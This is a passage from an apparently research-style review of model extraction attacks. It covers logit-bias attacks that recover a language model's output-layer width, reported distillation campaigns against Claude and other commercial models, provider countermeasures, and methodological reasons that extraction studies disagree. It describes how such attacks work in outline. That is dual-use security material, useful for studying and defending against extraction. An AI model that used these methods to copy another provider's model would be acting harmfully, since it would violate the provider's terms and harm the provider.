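OpenAI and Google responded to Carlini and colleagues' attack by changing their interfaces to block it or make it more expensive. The attack costs about ten times as much if customers can't use logit bias and see log probabilities in the same query. Hiding the probabilities altogether doesn't stop extraction, because a copier can adjust the biases until a different token becomes the model's first choice. The best method of this kind took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 for the main attack. Finlayson and colleagues concluded that removing logit bias would work, since no one knew how to recover the full scores without it, but customers have legitimate uses for it.

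A provider could also add random noise to the logits. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, tested this on an artificial model with a width of 64. The error in the recovered weights grew in proportion to the noise, but the width could still be recovered when the noise was as large as the typical logit. Noise may therefore hide the weights better than the width. Carlini and colleagues suggested disguising the width by adding dummy dimensions to the output layer, and used this method to make GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024.

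They saw no obvious way to extend the attack below the output layer. Khilar argues that part of the problem is that different layers can produce identical outputs. In one artificial model, the outputs left 1,792 of the 2,048 degrees of freedom in a layer's weights undetermined. That share follows from the model's design, in which inputs used only 8 of 64 dimensions, so it isn't an estimate for real models. Another of Khilar's examples is more general. Adding two neurons that cancel each other makes a layer wider without changing any output, so no query can reveal the layer's true width.

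### Low rank beyond the next token

The output layer limits the rank of the scores for the next token, but not of the scores for longer continuations. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, arranged these longer scores in matrices, with the starts of texts as rows and possible continuations as columns. For a wide range of open models, a low-rank matrix approximated the scores well. This structure was absent at the start of training and emerged early in pre-training, so it depends on what the model learns as well as on its architecture.

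This structure allows a different kind of copying. The researchers wrote one prompt's scores as a combination of the scores for unrelated prompts, some of them nonsense. They could then generate a coherent continuation of the first prompt while querying the model only on the unrelated prompts.

*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) proves that a copier can learn any model with low logit rank from its logits. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the rank, the vocabulary and the length of the text, and depth doesn't appear in the bound. However, the theorem requires the approximation error to fall much faster with rank than it does in practice. In OLMo2-1b, a one-billion-parameter model, the error fell roughly as 1/d^0.1, where d is the rank. At that rate, halving the error requires a rank about 1,000 (2¹⁰) times higher. A simplified version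 of the algorithm learned to write readable but odd sentences from a very small model trained on children's stories.

### Training on a language model's answers

A company that wants to compete with a language model needs the model's abilities rather than its width, and can get some of them by training its own model on the original's written answers. This training doesn't require logits, so restricting logit bias doesn't prevent it.

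Written answers can also contain far more information than class labels such as "cat" or "dog". By the counting argument for hard labels, one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 provides at most 16.6 bits, so a 1,000-token answer could provide up to 16,600 bits. Real text provides much less than this maximum because it is predictable.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of this kind of copying, by training on the answers of its Claude models. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts: 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 150,000 by DeepSeek. The requests concentrated on coding, tool use and reasoning. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

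OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek that month in a letter to a US House committee. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reported that the letter described a shift from collecting written-out reasoning to combining generated data, large-scale cleaning and further training on preferences. By September, eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that US agencies had accused six China-based firms of copying from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

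Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), also published in September, gave much higher counts than the February report:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 |

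The totals are hard to compare because they cover different periods. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but DeepSeek averaged over 860,000 exchanges a day, while Moonshot averaged about 250,000 if its count covers all three months. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* cites an earlier figure for Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges from 22 April to 5 June.

These totals also aren't query budgets in the sense used for image classifiers. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected, and other companies used Claude to grade their own models' answers or to help with their research. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes most distillation as this sort of processing, in which a company uses many tokens to produce a few good ones for training. It also argues that distillation helps most with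 abilities for which the company doesn't yet have a full training process.

Anthropic reports from its own research that distillation can substantially improve a model with fewer exchanges than these companies collected, and that training on a strong model's reasoning can improve a student in subjects the collected answers hardly mention. If so, the number of exchanges about a subject is a poor guide to how much of the target's ability in that subject the student has gained.

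None of these reports compares architectures in a controlled way. The companies had different models, budgets and purposes, and the traffic counts don't show how closely any resulting model agrees with Claude. Krishna and colleagues varied the architecture of both target and substitute while keeping the task and queries the same, but they used only two sizes of BERT. Carlini and colleagues, and Finlayson and colleagues, measured models of different widths, but they were trying to find the width and didn't test how well a substitute could learn each model's behaviour.

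This leaves little support for broader claims about architecture. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) states that extraction becomes much easier as commercial providers standardise on transformers. The BERT experiments can't confirm this because BERT and XLNet are both transformers, and QANet, the only substitute with a different design, also lacked their pre-training.

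What the interface returns has had a clearer effect on extraction. Anthropic now gives customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, and in October 2026 it described further restrictions on access to that reasoning. Early evidence in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) suggests that its new methods reduced the data collected by distillers by 90% to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* adds that this data was measured in reasoning tokens and that Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts.

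## Why results from different studies disagree

Extraction experiments usually differ in more than one way, so two studies can both report accurate measurements and still reach opposite conclusions about which networks are easy to copy. Some of these conflicts disappear once the measurements are made comparable, while others would need a new experiment to resolve.

### How little the published attacks overlap

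Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers and sorted the attacks by what the attacker knows. They distinguished four kinds of query data, three kinds of answer (hard labels, probabilities, or explanations), and whether the substitute has the same architecture as the target. This gives 24 combinations, and they argue that attacks can be compared fairly only within the same combination. No combination contains more than 11 papers, more than half contain three or fewer, and six are empty.

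Papers in the same combination can still differ in whether their models were pre-trained. The sorting leaves this out because so few papers report it. Only 7 of the 47 report whether the target model was pre-trained, and 18 report whether the substitute model was.

The choice of target architecture also tends to go with the choice of dataset. These are the numbers of experiments in the review for three common targets:

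| Target | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 17 | 2 | 2 | 11 | 4 |
| AlexNet | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| LeNet | 0 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

In these 47 papers, researchers attacked LeNet, a small early convolutional network, almost entirely on images of digits and clothing. Pooling the results might well show that LeNet is easier to copy than ResNet-34, but not whether the difference came from the network or the task. None of the papers covers an attack on a vision transformer, so the evidence on transformers comes from a few other studies, such as PINCH.

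The number of queries per image in the target's training set varies even more. Most attacks used between 0.01 and 1, while data-free attacks that made millions of queries used at least 100.

### Accuracy, fidelity and lucky guesses

No single metric appears in all 47 papers, and the choice of metric can reverse a study's conclusion. Suppose target A classifies 80% of test images correctly, its copy classifies 84% correctly, and the two agree on 78%. Target B classifies 95% correctly, its copy classifies 82% correctly, and they agree on 81%. A researcher who reports the copies' accuracy would conclude that the more accurate target is harder to copy, while one who reports fidelity, the rate at which a copy agrees with its target, would conclude that it is easier. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend reporting both metrics, along with the target's own accuracy.

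Raw fidelity also gives credit for guessing. If the classes are equally common, a copy that guesses at random agrees with its target on 1/10 of images with ten classes and 1/1,000 with a thousand. A standard correction rescales fidelity F so that chance agreement c counts as 0 and perfect agreement as 1:

corrected fidelity = (F − c) / (1 − c)

Correcting fidelity for chance agreement can reverse the order of two results. A fidelity of 30% with ten classes becomes 0.22, while 25% with a thousand classes becomes 0.25. In PINCH's ImageNet test, fidelity is 12 points lower with 1,000 classes than with 10, but only about 5 points lower after the correction.

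The correction matters even more when one class dominates. If a medical model labels 90% of scans healthy, a copy that labels every scan healthy has 90% fidelity and a corrected score of 0. But the correction removes only the benefit of guessing, so it doesn't account for a thousand-class task being harder to learn than a ten-class one.

### Budgets, and what to divide them by

A query budget may be far larger than the attack needed. When Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber copied a ResNet-34 with generated pictures, active learning gave 78.55% fidelity after 10,000 queries and 78.79% after 20,000. Using all 45,000 pictures gave 77.28%. A paper that reported only the last experiment would make copying this target seem to need more than four times as many queries as it did.

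Reported query budgets can also omit some of the queries an attack used. In the same experiments, the copier chose training settings by measuring fidelity on another 5,000 images, which requires the target's labels. An attack listed at 1,000 queries may therefore have used 6,000. The 2025 review recommends counting these queries in the total.

Dividing the number of queries by the target's parameter count creates another problem. 45,000 queries come to 9 per thousand parameters against SimpleNet and 2 against the larger ResNet-34, so the attack looks four times as efficient against the larger network even if both copies are equally good. Queries per parameter makes sense for attacks that solve for weights, because every weight is an unknown, but a substitute only has to learn the target's behaviour.

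Dividing the number of queries by the number of training images gives 0.9 for both networks, which describes this attack better. But this ratio doesn't account for the number of classes. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training images, so 50,000 queries is one per image on either dataset, but the copier gets about 5,000 examples of each class on CIFAR-10 and 500 on CIFAR-100.

### Weak substitutes that make targets look strong

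A copy's low accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that its target was hard to learn from, because the substitute may do little better when trained on the same images with correct labels. Suppose a copy of a transformer reaches 35% accuracy and a copy of a ResNet reaches 80%, each using its target's architecture. With correct labels, the same two substitutes reach 36% and 91%. Learning from the target instead lowered accuracy by 1 point for the transformer and 11 points for the ResNet, so if either target was hard to learn from, it was the ResNet.

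Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber suggest training a substitute with correct labels to judge whether it suits its task. This would also be a useful control in any comparison of targets, and could show how much of the low fidelity of PINCH's transformers was due to their substitutes.

### Test sets and repeated runs

Changing the test images can change which target looks easier to copy. Liang and colleagues copied the facial expression services of Amazon and Face++ using four collections of faces. Each time, they queried the service with 80% of a collection and measured fidelity on the rest:

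| Face collection | Amazon | Face++ |
|---|---|---|
| KDEF | 77.8% | 73.6% |
| EXPW | 71.1% | 68.4% |
| RAFDB | 63.5% | 66.8% |
| FER+ | 63.2% | 64.3% |

Amazon's service was easier to copy than Face++'s on two image collections and harder on the other two. A copy's measured fidelity also depends on the images used to test it. The copy of Amazon's service made with KDEF, whose subjects posed with exaggerated expressions, had 77.8% fidelity on other KDEF images but only 33.6% on RAFDB.

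Liang and colleagues reached 74% fidelity on Face++ with KDEF, compared with 81% for an earlier attack, CloudLeak. They suggest that the gap may come from their untrained substitute model and from CloudLeak's synthetic test images. The review recommends leaving a dataset's standard test set unchanged, because using part of it for queries makes small differences between papers hard to interpret.

Small differences may also be due to chance. With 10,000 test images and a fidelity of about 80%, the choice of test images alone could easily shift the difference between two copies by a percentage point. The one-point drop in fidelity from a 20-layer to a 44-layer ResNet in *MER-Inspector* is within that range, even without counting the random variation in training both networks.

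Repeating an experiment measures some of the variation between runs, but not the effect of a different set-up. Liang and colleagues tested the basic attack on Amazon's service with 1,024 RAFDB queries in two experiments. It reached 53.5% fidelity in their test of active learning and 43.5% in their test of altered images. Both figures have a spread of about half a percentage point across repeated runs, so some setting must have differed between the two experiments.

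### Several meanings of complexity

Studies may disagree about which datasets are complex, even if they agree that complexity makes extraction harder. ImageNet has 10 times as many classes as CIFAR-100 and 26 times as many training images. In PINCH, the cumulative spectral gradient, which measures how much classes overlap, was 8 times as high for an ImageNet subset as for CIFAR-100. But the average error rate of the public models in SECURITYNET was only about 1.25 times as high on ImageNet as on CIFAR-100.

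Measures of dataset complexity sometimes contradict each other. Oliynyk and colleagues use the number of training images as a rough measure of a task's complexity. By that measure, STL-10 is simple, because it has only 5,000 labelled training images, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10. ML-DOCTOR ranked it the most complex of four datasets because of the variety of objects in its pictures.

A target model's complexity can mean its number of layers, its number of parameters or how complicated its learned function is. A claim like "complex models resist extraction" can't be tested until its author says which one they mean.

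### Are accurate targets easier or harder to copy?

The most direct conflict is over whether more accurate targets are easier to extract. In *MER-Inspector*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues report a positive correlation of 0.94 between a target's accuracy and the success of extraction, and present it as further confirmation of a significant correlation they attribute to *SECURITYNET*. But *SECURITYNET* found negative correlations, from −0.60 to −0.87, for ordinary public models. It found a strong positive correlation only for a group of inaccurate models, mostly from research on adversarial examples.

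The choice of metric doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. SECURITYNET mainly reports the copy's accuracy and *MER-Inspector* its fidelity, but Zhang, Hu and colleagues published both figures for every target. Across their 16 CIFAR-10 targets, both metrics have a correlation of 0.95 with target accuracy. The LeViT transformers, which had poor copies, don't account for the positive sign, since the correlation for fidelity is still 0.89 without them.

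The choice of substitute model is a more likely cause of the disagreement. In *MER-Inspector*, the substitute always had the same architecture as the target, so a DenseNet target was paired with a DenseNet substitute, which learns CIFAR-10 well. A target's accuracy therefore partly reflects how capable its substitute is. SECURITYNET used a ResNet-18 substitute against every target, so more accurate targets did not get more capable substitutes.

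The experiments by Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber show how much this can matter. The next table compares two of their targets, a pre-trained ResNet-34 with 97.1% accuracy and a SimpleNet with 91.8%. The figures are percentage-point differences after 45,000 queries, and a positive number means that the more accurate target had the better copy.

| Query images | Substitute | Difference in fidelity | Difference in the copy's accuracy |
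|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | same architecture as each target | +6.23 | +6.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34 for both | +4.89 | +0.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | SimpleNet for both | −0.28 | −0.15 |
| Artificial | ResNet-18 for both | −4.78 | −5.07 |

For the same two targets, the effect of accuracy is clearly positive, close to zero or clearly negative, depending on the substitute and the queries. The metric matters in the second row, where fidelity rises by almost five points but accuracy hardly changes.

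Using the same substitute for every target doesn't by itself explain SECURITYNET's negative correlations. Pape and colleagues did this too, and their more accurate targets had more faithful copies. But their copier received only hard labels, while the copier in SECURITYNET trained on probabilities. The studies' targets also became accurate in different ways. Zhang, Hu and colleagues trained theirs with nearly identical settings, so the differences in accuracy came mostly from the architecture. SECURITYNET's public models came from many developers, whose methods for raising accuracy may also have made the probabilities less useful to a copier.

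This last step is still a guess, but attacks with hard labels could test it. Repeating the attacks in *MER-Inspector* with the same substitute model for every target would show how much the choice of substitute affects the results.

When a commercial service updates its model, researchers can compare attacks on the old and new versions while keeping the substitute the same. Liang and colleagues attacked older versions of such services using HAPI, an archive of 1.76 million queries made to them from 2020 to 2022. Between 2020 and 2021, Microsoft's accuracy on FER+ rose by 3.0 points and the copy's fidelity rose by 5.9. On film reviews, Amazon's accuracy fell by 1.1 points and the copy's fidelity fell by 2.4. Both changes are consistent with a positive relation between accuracy and fidelity, but two cases are weak evidence. The archive also kept only the highest score for each answer, so the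 researchers filled in the others by dividing the remaining probability equally.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

A *crossed design* tests every combination of the factors' values. To compare targets this way, a researcher would attack every target with the same set of substitute models, instead of giving each target its own.

The targets could be ResNets, DenseNets, ConvNeXts and vision transformers. Each family would need a shallow network, a deeper one of the same width, and a deeper but narrower one with as many parameters as the shallow one. Comparing the first and third would show the effect of depth at a fixed parameter count.

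For the data, CIFAR-100 offers a convenient control, because every image has both one of 100 detailed labels and one of 20 broader ones. Training targets on each set of labels changes the number of classes but not the images. To vary accuracy, the researcher could train half of the targets on fewer images. That might also change how much they memorise, so it would be worth checking the result with targets whose training stopped early. With three random seeds for each kind of target, the total is

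4 families × 3 versions × 2 label sets × 2 accuracy levels × 3 seeds = 144 targets

The copier would attack each target with three well-tuned substitutes from different families, two sources of queries, two kinds of answer and three query budgets, which makes 36 attacks per target and 5,184 in all. Every substitute would also need a control trained on correct labels. This is about ten times as many copies as Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber trained, but each one would take little compute because the images are small, and testing a well-chosen fraction of the combinations would answer most of the questions.

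Krishna and colleagues tested all four pairings of 24-layer and 12-layer BERT models as target and substitute. On the sentence-pair task, copies of the larger target averaged 75.2% accuracy across the two substitutes, and copies of the smaller target averaged 76.0%. Across the two targets, the larger substitute averaged 77.1% and the smaller one 74.1%. The size of the substitute therefore changed average accuracy by more than three times as much as the size of the target. These averages don't show the advantage of using a substitute the same size as the target, which is an *interaction* between the two.

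If some architectures are inherently harder to copy, they should stay near the bottom when targets are ranked by how well they are copied, whichever substitute model the copier uses. If the ranking changes with the substitute, the difficulty depends on the combination of target and substitute. Researchers should also compare architectures with and without adjusting for the target's accuracy. A better architecture usually produces a more accurate target, so adjusting for accuracy removes part of the architecture's effect.

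Existing studies cover parts of this design. *MER-Inspector* and ML-DOCTOR tested each architecture on each dataset, but the substitute always had the same architecture as the target. A 2023 study by Yan and colleagues comes closer, since according to the review it paired four substitutes with four targets on each of four datasets.

### From the laboratory to commercial services

Liang and colleagues tested six conclusions from earlier research on commercial services, and judged that none of them held fully. The clearest failure was the conclusion that altering queries to lie near the substitute's decision boundary helps. Such queries raised fidelity to Amazon's service on FER+ by about five points at the largest budget tested, but usually lowered it against Face++. Some of the other tests were less direct. For example, the researchers couldn't test whether matching the target's architecture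 helps, because the companies don't disclose it, so they could only show that changing the substitute made little difference.

The same secrecy makes differences between services hard to explain. With RAFDB faces, fidelity was about 20 points higher for Microsoft's service than for Amazon's. The gap may come from the models' architectures, but Amazon's service also chooses among eight emotions while the others use seven, and the companies may differ in their training data and in how they process images and scores.

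Researchers often test attacks with more freedom than a customer of a commercial service has. Liang and colleagues note that commercial services reject images of random noise, which rules out some data-free attacks. Oliynyk and colleagues cite a survey of deployed models in which the most common answer was that outsiders couldn't query the model. Unlimited access was the second most common, and some respondents allowed fewer than 1,000 or even 100 queries. Most laboratory experiments used between 10,000 and 50,000 queries.

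Less detailed answers offered little protection against extraction. Google's face service rates the likelihood of each emotion with one of five phrases, from "very unlikely" to "very likely". When Liang and colleagues rounded other companies' scores in a similar way, fidelity fell by an average of 1.7 points for Amazon and did not change consistently for Face++.

A commercial target can also change during an experiment. Amazon's text service gave the same label in 2020 and 2021 for only 83% of the film reviews, so an attacker who sent queries both before and after the update would have trained the copy on labels from two different models. Microsoft has since withdrawn its emotion service, so nobody can repeat the attacks on it.

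More recent sources suggest that commercial models are still vulnerable to extraction. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes extraction as a threat to commercial prediction services in general, and cites attackers who reconstructed financial prediction and risk models through repeated queries. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2026 also suggest that commercial models are vulnerable, though the traffic counts don't measure the fidelity of any resulting copies.
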